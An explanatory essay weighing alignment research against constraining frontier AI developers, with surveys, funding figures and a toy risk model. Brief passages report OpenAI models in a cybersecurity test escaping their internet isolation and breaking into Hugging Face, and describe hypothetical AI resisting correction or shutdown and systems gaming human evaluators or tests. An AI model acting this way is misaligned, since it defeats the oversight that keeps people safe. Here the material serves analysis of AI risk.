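# Should AI safety researchers work on alignment or try to constrain other developers?

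## What are the two strategies?

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent harm from AI. Many people in the field think AI systems far more capable than today's could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, but they disagree about what safety researchers should do about it. Some want researchers to work out how to build such systems safely. They think that most AI researchers pose no immediate danger, that opposing them achieves little, and that important technical problems get hardly any attention. Others reply that a safe design won't help if a capable but careless team builds something dangerous first, so somebody has to slow, regulate or stop the developers.

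The disagreement predates most of the companies it now concerns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, classified strategies in 2008 by how many people each one needs to cooperate. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, listed open questions, including how hard it is to create safe AI, how to lower the risk of an arms race and which interventions to put first. One commenter replied that trying to stop people from building dangerous AI would probably fail, but that offering to help companies make their systems safer could work. Another suggested that it might be right to push developers not to build human-level AI at all.

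### Alignment, capabilities and the frontier

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) define it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* as making AI meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values". They note that current work leans towards behaviour, and warn that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent. The difference between behaviour and goals matters because a system could behave well in every test and still pursue something else once the tests are over.

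Alignment research is technical work on how to make AI systems aligned and how to check that they are. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by the AI company Anthropic, separates projects that develop training methods to make models more helpful, honest and harmless from projects that try to expose where those methods fail. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whatever the task. Alignment and capabilities research overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer, which makes it both better behaved and easier to sell. Safety researchers still argue over whether this work counted as safety research, and Anthropic thinks it did.

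A frontier developer is one of the few organisations able to train the most capable current models. The research group Epoch AI tracks the computing power of the largest frontier developers, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

### Why some researchers fear a catastrophe

Developers build a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts a huge number of parameters until the outputs score well. They do not write its behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what it will do in a new situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can go wrong. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right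 more often. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. That error is harmless in a game, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, argues in *The Problem* (2025) that it would be lethal in a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all intellectual tasks. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the system off or change the goal, so a system that pursued the wrong one would have reason to resist correction. Its developers might not see this coming, and Anthropic compares them to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves.

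Nobody knows how likely this is. Humans would lose control only if an AI system had the capability to undermine oversight, a propensity to use it, and a deployment that gave it the chance. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. AI researchers in general give much lower estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) includes results from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 of them gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). He considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence that arises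 when AI improves AI, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some security specialists see a familiar problem in such cases. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits told Peter Hall, for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026), that they have generally been security incidents, which better security practice can address. The probabilities given for extinction are judgements rather than measurements, but even the survey's median of 5% would be a large risk to the whole species.

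### The range of constraint

Constraint here means any attempt to slow, redirect, regulate or stop what other developers build. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace lists mostly mundane options and complains that people worried about AI had dismissed the whole idea of slowing it down because they pictured either terrorism or an implausibly perfect world agreement.

The mildest option is to not contribute, which means declining to work on making AI more capable or to fund that work. The next is to persuade colleagues, funders and chip makers to hold back as well. If they disagree, Grace suggests negotiating with them, paying them or criticizing them publicly. One person can take several of these steps at once. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with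 our lives". That July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had tried a gentler form of persuasion, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately pace automated AI development.

Other measures limit access to what developers need for their work. A company can keep useful results to itself, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did so with capabilities research. Journals could certify that a result exists without printing the details. Grace cites the precedent of the physicist Leo Szilárd, who arranged with colleagues in the 1940s to keep nuclear findings out of print so that they would not help Germany. Restrictions on the production, sale and export of chips would limit computing power. Grace also wants laboratories to agree in advance on precautions, including pauses, for particular situations, as geneticists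 did at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA.

Governments can also constrain developers by law, with rules that range from a duty to publish paperwork to a moratorium. MIRI wants governments to halt development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes doing this by treaty, on the ground that a halt requires coordination among "all relevant companies and governments". Such a halt is by far the most demanding item on the list, and critics of constraint tend to have it in mind when they call the whole strategy hopeless.

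Arguments about constraint also tend to conflate opposing other researchers with regulating a few companies, which is very different. California's Senate Bill 53, whose text the policy database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), regulates companies. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law places no duties on a doctoral student who publishes a better training algorithm, and legislators could pass it without denouncing such researchers.

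So an argument against one act may not apply to the other. Grace quotes the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who feared that a push to slow AI research through regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety people as enemies. That is a serious worry about rules on research in general, but a much weaker objection to a disclosure duty on a handful of very rich firms. The narrow kind of law has other weaknesses. SB 53 requires disclosure but does little to slow anyone down, and according to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators had already dropped a requirement for independent audits to meet opponents' concerns. It also leaves out developers below the computing threshold. The legislature acknowledged in the text that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk too and may need a separate law.

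### A formula for comparing them

Both strategies fit into one formula:

**risk = sum over developers of (chance that the developer is first) × (chance that its system causes a catastrophe)**

"First" here means first to build a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Alignment research tries to reduce the second factor, the danger of the system once somebody has built it. Constraint mostly changes the first factor, by making one developer more likely to be first and another less likely, or else it delays the system, which helps if people use the time well. Some constraints also reduce the second factor directly, such as a law that forces a developer to take precautions.

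Suppose there are only two developers, one careful and one careless. The careful one gives up more speed for safety than the careless one does. All the numbers below are invented.

| Case | Careful developer: first × catastrophe | Careless developer: first × catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Better alignment methods | 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.29 |
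| Constraint that holds back the careless developer | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Constraint that slows only the careful developer | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.44 |

At the starting point, the careless developer is less likely to win but accounts for two thirds of the risk, which affects both strategies. Better alignment methods reduce the total risk by 0.07, but 0.04 of that reduction comes from the careless developer adopting them. If it ignores them, the risk falls only to 0.33.

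Constraint does slightly better than alignment research in the third row, but increases the risk in the fourth. In each case, it moves 0.2 of the chance of winning from one developer to the other and changes the risk by 0.08. Supporting a policy with no idea which developer it will slow therefore gains nothing on average. With these numbers, a constraint is worth having only if it is more likely than not to slow the more dangerous developer, leaving aside any time it gains.

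The 0.08 also depends on how much the two developers differ. If their systems were equally dangerous, it would make no difference who won. MIRI's position is close to this. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 with the careful developer and 0.95 with the careless one, the same shift in the race lowers the risk by only one percentage point. Someone who believes numbers like these would care much more about stopping the race than about who wins it, which is why the most pessimistic people in the field ask for a moratorium rather than support for the more careful developer.

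The formula treats the two factors as separate. But in a race, each developer gains by being first and can move faster by skipping precautions, so pressure from a rival can make both systems more dangerous. Formal race models are designed to capture this effect. The formula also covers only the first dangerous system. That is reasonable if the first one determines what happens next, as people who expect AI to improve itself very quickly tend to think, but it is a poor fit if the tenth developer to build one can do as much damage as the first.

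### What the choice turns on

The choice between the strategies depends heavily on how hard alignment is. Anthropic sketched three possibilities in 2023. In the optimistic one, existing methods are already nearly enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build it. Alignment research is most useful in the intermediate case. In the pessimistic case, its main use is to provide evidence of its own failure that is early and clear enough for governments to act on. But Anthropic admits that a pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

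A second unknown is whether developers use the methods alignment researchers give them. Casper and colleagues judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. Those were ordinary incidents, far from superintelligence, but they suggest that the careless developer's 0.6 depends on adoption as well as the state of the science, and that some problems that seem to need alignment research actually require constraining developers.

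A leader that slows down for safety can do so only until its followers catch up, so the size of its lead also matters. The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, gives a rough idea of that lead. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight models 6 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, and Casper and colleagues give a range of 3 to 12 months across capabilities generally. If those gaps hold for the systems that matter, a careful developer acting alone could slow down by months, not years, before others caught up. Whether the third or fourth row of the table applies depends on whether a given law or campaign would slow the followers as well, or only the leader that takes it seriously.

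Finally, a single researcher cannot set either factor and has to ask what one more person would add. Casper and colleagues find that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. This suggests that safety work as a whole is neglected, meaning that few people work on it relative to its importance. It does not show whether the next alignment result or the next workable regulation is scarcer, or whether the alignment result would also help someone build a more capable system sooner.

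## Why work on neglected alignment problems rather than oppose other researchers?

A researcher can start on a technical problem without anyone's permission, but has to persuade, outvote or regulate other researchers to stop their work, and most of them want to continue. Supporters of alignment research add that few people work on it, that any developer can use a published solution, and that researchers are better at research than at politics. They conclude that a safety researcher should work on a neglected alignment problem rather than try to stop other researchers. Some of these premises are better supported than others.

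### How many people have to cooperate

Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", classifies strategies by how many people must agree to them. A unanimous strategy fails catastrophically if a single person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the United Nations, to act in a particular way. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task.

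He called unanimous strategies unworkable. He thought majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but only after decades and with a good deal of luck, and that they look easier than they are because historians write about the movements that won. He advised against starting such a campaign without being willing to devote a lifetime to it. "Ordinarily, local strategies are most plausible", he concluded. He considered raising $100 million hard, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

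On this view, a small group can speed up a good technology on its own, while "slowing down a dangerous technology is a difficult majoritarian strategy" and halting one tends to require unanimity. Yudkowsky would not argue even for limiting the use of supercomputers in AI research. He doubted the benefit, expected the whole AI community to fight the idea, and pointed out that computers, unlike enriched uranium, were already in everybody's wristwatch and dishwasher. He conceded that regulators might be able to control a small set of extremely expensive machines, which is roughly what frontier developers now depend on.

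How many people must cooperate also depends on what AI will be able to do. If the first powerful system cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of aligned systems can protect people from a few misaligned ones, then most developers have to get alignment right, but a few can fail. If one misaligned system can destroy humanity whatever the others do, and nothing can stop people from building more systems, then every developer has to get it right every time. Yudkowsky considered that case hopeless. He planned for a third possibility, in which the first AI past some threshold either wipes out humanity or prevents any later AI from doing so. Only one team would have to succeed, but it must do so at the first attempt, before anyone builds AI to a lower standard. He thought preparing for this case would also help if AI improved more slowly.

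The field has since received several times the $100 million. Coefficient Giving, its largest funder, committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Nobody has yet built what Yudkowsky had in mind. A local strategy works only if a determined group can finish the task, and nobody knows how much this task would cost. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a forum post about MIRI's old plan to build an aligned AI itself, attributes MIRI's change of course mainly to new evidence about the difficulty of alignment. MIRI, which supported Yudkowsky's work on the chapter, now wants a worldwide halt, the sort of strategy he had called impossible.

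He also compared research with the largest political change available. California's SB 53, for example, is also majoritarian by his definition, but it needed only the approval of one state legislature and the governor's signature.

### One more person in a small field

When Yudkowsky wrote the chapter in 2007, he found almost no technical literature on making advanced AI safe. This was more because AI researchers had not noticed the gap than because they had rejected the subject. One competent newcomer can make a visible difference in a field with so little existing work.

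The usual way to put numbers on this is to assume logarithmic returns. If *n* people work on a problem,

**progress = k × ln(n)**

where *k* stands for how much the problem matters and how readily it yields to work. One more person then adds about *k/n*. With the same *k*, that comes to *k*/50 in a field of 50 people and *k*/1,000 in a field of 1,000, so the newcomer to the small field adds 20 times as much. Each doubling of a field brings the same amount of progress, but the small field needs 50 recruits to double and the large one needs 1,000.

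The curve flattens because early workers take the easiest results and later ones increasingly duplicate each other. The curve is still an assumption, and the factor of 20 depends on it. If progress grew with the square root of *n*, a newcomer to the small field would add about 4.5 times as much as a newcomer to the large one. If it grew in proportion to *n*, both would add the same amount. Returns may even rise for a while in very small fields, since a lone researcher has no mentor and nobody to check the work.

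In a 2019 interview, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, which could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. He thought a concerted effort by people concerned with the long-term future could cut the loss to about 5%, largely because so few people were working on the problem. The estimate is now dated. It predates ChatGPT, and Christiano said that evidence from more powerful systems was the main thing likely to change his mind.

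A total like that doesn't show what each person contributes. Suppose, to use invented staffing numbers, that the field gained Christiano's five percentage points by growing from 50 people to 1,000. The average recruit would have contributed about 0.005 points. Under logarithmic returns, however, the first recruit would have added 0.033 points and the last only 0.0017, about a third of the average. Someone deciding whether to join should look at the last recruit's contribution, however worthwhile the field as a whole has been.

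The economist Robin Hanson, interviewed in the same series, thought that about a hundred people were enough for the time being. He argued that effort pays off better once a problem is clear or there is a concrete design to work on, and he thought alignment researchers had neither. They now have plenty of concrete systems to experiment on, so his reason for waiting is much weaker, at least for research on systems like today's.

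### Problems that companies will solve anyway

Even when few people work on a problem, a new researcher adds little if somebody else would have done the same work anyway. A person's contribution is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what happens if they don't. This consideration, called replaceability, rules out much work that looks like alignment research.

Companies that sell AI have to make it follow instructions, stop inventing facts and avoid insulting customers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces how research directions in the field begin and what becomes of them, finds that reinforcement learning from human feedback became part of mainstream machine learning. A safety researcher who refines it today is probably doing what some product team would soon have done anyway.

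Companies may neglect work on failures that would not hurt this year's sales. A company can ship a profitable product without knowing whether a model behaves well only because it can tell that it is being tested, how people can check work they don't understand, or whether a system's aims will survive when it helps to train its successor. The leading companies do employ people to study such questions, but customers are not forcing them to.

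Within the field, effort has also shifted away from foundations and strategy, which made up 67% of the events that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records for 2005 to 2013 and 6% for 2024 to 2026. Technical safety rose to about 60%. By a rough count in September 2025, about 120 people worked at organisations that mainly do interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and 8 worked at organisations that mainly do agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. If *k* were the same for both, one more theorist would add 15 times as much as one more interpretability researcher.

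That condition is in doubt. MIRI, which had been the largest employer of such theorists in that count, ended the work in 2024. A field can be small because nobody has noticed it, or because people tried it and left. Christiano was inclined to discount early failures. He thought clean algorithmic problems are usually solved within ten years or proved impossible, so a few unsuccessful attempts are little evidence of how hard a problem is. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed about clean problems but did not think alignment was one, because nobody can state it without vague notions such as what a system is "trying" to do.

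Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at around 90% even without extra work by people focused on the long term, largely because he expected mainstream researchers to anticipate and fix problems. If he was right, opposing those researchers makes little sense, but they will also do much of what a dedicated alignment researcher would do. Adam Gleave, interviewed in the same series, said many AI researchers felt that safety work was premature because hundreds of times more people would take it up later. He still saw value in laying the foundations for them. So early work is most useful where it saves time for later researchers, who will have little to spare.

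### Who will use the answer?

Alignment researchers don't need to know which company will win the race, because they can publish a method that a developer in any country can use without a treaty or a court order. Yudkowsky also relied on methods spreading, writing that as long as somebody knows how to build a stable, aligned AI, "researchers will learn from each other's successes and repeat them". He suggested that legislators could help by requiring researchers to report their safety strategies.

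But he wrote that about the case in which most developers have to get alignment right. Even if one group discovers a method, many groups have to adopt it, so a strategy that starts as a local one can end up majoritarian. The invented example with two developers had the same weakness, since more than half of the gain from better alignment methods came from the careless developer using them.

The safety methods that companies are most likely to adopt also tend to be the ones they would develop themselves. Companies took up learning from human feedback because it improved their products, and for the same reason they might well have developed it without much help from safety researchers. If a method slows development and brings in no revenue, companies are unlikely to invent it, so research on it stays neglected, but a careless company is also unlikely to use it. The most attractive problems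 for an outside researcher are therefore those that companies have little reason to solve but whose solutions they could adopt cheaply. A quick test for hidden aims would be one such solution. Companies would probably adopt a training method that doubled the cost of a model only if the law required it.

### Research skills and political skills

People with doctorates in machine learning have spent years learning skills that are much more useful in alignment research than in a legislator's office. Policy jobs often require detailed knowledge of one government and contacts inside it. Many also require living in Washington or Brussels, and some are open only to citizens or people with a security clearance. A good researcher who switches to lobbying may still be mediocre at it after years of work.

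The argument that people with technical skills should work on alignment is weaker for junior researchers. AI safety research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If one promising candidate goes into policy instead, another takes their place, and alignment research loses only the difference between what the two would have contributed. Governance fellowships produce perhaps several hundred people a year, and governance organisations appear to be short of people who understand both the technology and how governments work. Experienced researchers who can supervise others are much harder to replace, so the argument applies mainly to them.

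### Which field is smaller now?

Neglectedness supports alignment research over constraining other developers only if alignment research is more neglected. In 2022 a rough estimate put about 300 full-time staff in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. By 2025 technical staff had roughly doubled and non-technical staff had grown about fivefold. The last column of the table applies the logarithmic formula and assumes equal *k*, which is probably false.

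| Organisations | Full-time staff, 2025 | Added by one more person, relative to technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 620 | 1 |
| All non-technical work | 490 | 1.3 |
| Advocacy groups only | 80 | 8 |

The figure for constraint lies somewhere between the last two rows, because non-technical work includes the European AI Office, which helps to enforce a law, but also forecasters and academics who don't constrain anyone. The counts are also rough. They omit university researchers who do relevant work without calling it AI safety, and they include people who mostly do other things. One Cambridge centre is counted as having 25 staff, although a member guessed that only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Both strategies are tiny compared with the companies' main business. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), Olson wrote that the people focused on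 making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and compared the investment in safety roles to a rounding error.

Funding is harder to divide between research and policy, because funders overlap and seldom publish a split. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $409 million in 2025 and lists a grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical group. Coefficient planned to spend $1 billion in 2026 across several kinds of catastrophic risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is smaller, at $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Its founding donor, Jaan Tallinn, lists speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his priorities, along with more constructive uses of the technology.

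Direct political work gets far less money. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million lobbying the US federal government that year, though on all subjects, not only AI. Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman has backed heavily, had $125 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. Part of the gap exists because US tax law strictly limits lobbying by ordinary charities, which keeps much foundation money away from it. The donor adviser Longview named US policy advocacy as an underfunded priority in *Join 2000 People Donating Through the ECF* (2025).

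### Does the argument now favour constraint?

Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes the reasoning behind his gifts, judges policy and advocacy to be much more neglected than technical research. If he is right, anyone who chose alignment research because few people did it should at least consider advocacy. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens says he wants his donations to raise the chance of a global ban on superintelligence that lasts until someone proves it safe.

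The reply is that a field's size does not show its tractability, meaning how much progress an extra unit of effort produces. In the formula, tractability is part of *k*. One more person adds as much to technical research as to non-technical work if *k* is about 1.3 times as high for research, and nobody knows *k* precisely enough to rule out a difference that small. Compared with advocacy alone, research needs a *k* about eight times as high. Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect a low *k* for politics, and safety researchers may also lose developers' goodwill by opposing them. Dickens gave a reason to expect a low *k* for research in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), where he called it disturbingly likely that alignment research won't have solved the problem by the time superintelligence arrives. His argument is separate from neglectedness and stronger, because it would still hold if the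 two fields were the same size.

The logarithmic formula also leaves out the opposition that lobbying faces. In a toy model, the safety side's chance of winning a political fight equals its share of the total spending. If its opponents have $105 million, raising its budget from $310,000 by another million dollars adds about 0.94 percentage points to its chance of winning. If it already had $20 million, the extra million would add 0.67 points. The poorer campaign gains only 1.4 times as much from the money, whereas logarithmic returns would make it about 30 times as much. In real politics, a few well-placed experts can sometimes matter more than a large budget. But when the opposition is this rich, a campaign's small size is weak evidence that the next recruit or donation will achieve much.

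## Are most AI researchers an immediate danger?

Another reason Yudkowsky didn't campaign against other researchers was that he thought hardly any of them could build a dangerous AI. In the blog post *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), he recalls having lunch with the head of a corporate project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. The man had funding, plenty of computing power and better academic credentials than Yudkowsky. He was the kind of person journalists had in mind when they asked Yudkowsky whether there should be laws to stop people from creating AI. But he turned out to be a creationist, and Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could understand thinking well enough to build an AGI and still be a creationist.

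The creationist was an extreme case. Yudkowsky rated the typical person at an AGI conference as an above-average scientist, but well below leading figures in AI such as John McCarthy and Peter Norvig. McCarthy's generation had tried to build general AI because nobody yet knew how hard it was. By 2008 the best researchers knew, and had moved to problems they could solve, which left AGI to people who underestimated it. "They are not even dangerous, as individuals", he wrote. He worried instead about "the mob of them", whose members can learn from each other's partial successes and accumulate tricks. Natural selection produced human intelligence that way, without any understanding, by keeping whatever worked. He thought a crowd of ordinary engineers might produce an artificial intelligence in the same way and have about as little control over the result.

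This is why he didn't panic whenever another project promised general intelligence within five years. The project would almost certainly fail. The danger came from the accumulated results that researchers shared, and one more project would add so little to them that stopping it would barely help.

He cautioned that a breakthrough could bring "Norvig-class minds" into the field, and then nobody could judge future researchers by the present ones. He was writing about their ability to understand the theory of safe AI, but the point applies equally to their ability to build unsafe AI. The breakthrough came four years later, when three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network on two gaming graphics cards and easily won a major image-recognition contest. Large companies were soon competing for people who could do this work.

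Some readers objected at the time. One commenter, Ben G, doubted that Yudkowsky could assess people who thought very differently from him. Another expected AGI to grow out of small, continuous improvements to a service such as Google search, and thought 50 competent people would be worth more than one genius for that work. Yudkowsky told a critic that he had never said ordinary researchers couldn't contribute, only that they "couldn't have cracked it". Modern language models owe a great deal to gradual improvement by large teams, so Yudkowsky was more right about researchers as a group than about individuals needing genius.

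People who call most AI researchers harmless can mean that the researchers lack the skill to build a dangerous system, that they lack the money and computing power, that their work isn't leading toward such a system, or that they have good intentions and would listen to a warning. Yudkowsky relied mainly on their lack of skill. Their lack of computing power is now a much better reason to think them harmless.

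### AI can supply some of the missing skill

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one component of research skill, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data, and allowed 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Participants, both human and AI, only described experiments in words. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming ability didn't affect the outcome. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

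The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's for the same result, so a model that takes 20 hours to reach a result the expert reaches in 40 scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including the chip and the other AI agents, while a human attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, rose much more slowly and did not accelerate.

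These tasks suit AI unusually well, because a participant can find out quickly and reliably whether an idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the older Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be chance. They also found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' submissions. But they found none in the human experts' submissions either, so this is little evidence that the experts had something the models lacked. They did not test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

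Some evidence suggests that spending on AI agents often can't replace research skill. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars. The papers' own authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data, and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. These are only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, but judgement on open questions seems to be the hardest part of research skill to buy.

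A mediocre researcher can therefore rent part of an expert's skill for a few hundred dollars, which weakens Yudkowsky's original reason for calm. But the researcher won't necessarily catch up with a frontier developer, which can use the same models and often better ones it hasn't released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times. If good experimental judgement multiplies the value of computing power, as Jaffe and Sherburn's measure assumes, it is worth most to whoever has the most computing power.

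### Very few organisations can pay for a frontier model

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 spending comes to over $100 million a day, though part of it pays for serving customers. At the $2.50 an hour Jaffe and Sherburn used, the chip time for one attempt at their tasks costs $100. A university group can afford many experiments of that size without being close to able to train a frontier model.

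AI computing power is less concentrated than the spending might suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory had roughly another 15%, on the rough assumption that each uses half of its parent company's computing power. More than half was therefore elsewhere, and much of that was used to recommend videos and products or rented out to other businesses. Most organisations lack the money to bring enough of it together for one purpose and the staff to use it, but a large cloud company or a government could conceivably assemble the computing power and hire the staff.

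There is also no clear line between those with enough computing power and everyone else. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers the five largest American developers but notes that the leading Chinese ones are globally competitive with fewer resources. Even so, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that draws on Epoch AI's database of notable models.

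The research field is much larger. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) counted 165,226 different authors on AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. They invited about 100,000 of them to a survey and analysed 4,260 responses. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The remaining 23% included everyone in government and industry, from banks to carmakers, so only some of them can have worked for frontier developers. The true proportion at frontier developers may be higher, because the count missed company researchers who don't publish. But a campaign against "AI researchers" would mostly reach people who could not train a frontier model.

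### Harmless work adds up

Most researchers aren't trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) either. Someone who improves the detection of tumours in scans, for example, presumably isn't. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% said they would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly.

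But researchers cannot control what other people do with a published method. In 2022 a group mostly at Stanford University published FlashAttention, a way to compute a central operation in language models while moving less data around inside the chip. It made training and running these models cheaper for everyone, including the frontier developers. According to an older, rough count, university researchers produced perhaps 80% of the insights behind AI's capabilities at the time. Their share has probably fallen since, as the best-funded work moved into companies.

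*Reshaping the AI Industry*, a 2022 forum post, makes the general argument more harshly, calling the wider research community "an almost-optimal engine of apocalypse". Researchers build careers on papers that improve measured capabilities, have to publish constantly, and make most results public. The post puts the ratio of safety research to other AI research at 1 to 49. Such a system can be dangerous even if no individual in it intends harm or is especially capable.

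An individual researcher can be harmless even if the field as a whole is dangerous. Suppose the 165,226 authors contribute equally and would together need ten more years to produce a dangerous system. If one resigned, the others would need about half an hour longer. If 1% resigned (more than 1,600 people), the delay would be about five weeks. In reality contributions are very unequal, and the forum post assumes that the top researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than the median one. The resignation of a typical author would then cause a delay of less than half an hour, but the resignation of a few particular people could matter a good deal.

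Open-weight models also spread capabilities beyond the companies that paid for them. A university group can take a model that cost far more than the group's annual budget, find a better way to train it further, and publish the method. The company that released the model and its rivals can then adopt the improvement.

The people who run the largest series of surveys of AI researchers believe that frontier companies have published less in recent years at the main conferences and journals. Yudkowsky imagined a mob whose members all learned from each other, but frontier developers can now use everything other researchers publish, add their own unpublished results and apply both with far more computing power than anyone else. The wider field still contributes to the danger, but mostly through the few companies that can do this.

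Even a cautious industry would not remove the danger permanently. One commenter on the post argued that public algorithms would keep accumulating and computing would keep getting cheaper until somebody built an unsafe system in a basement. Persuading the industry to be cautious would give researchers more time to solve alignment, but they would still have to solve it.

### What researchers believe about the risk

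If researchers mean well, perhaps a warning is enough. Several large surveys suggest how many already accept that warning. The 2023 survey with the 5% median comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covered 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". There were three versions of the question, one of them limited to the next hundred years, and one version produced a median of 10% instead. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should get more priority.

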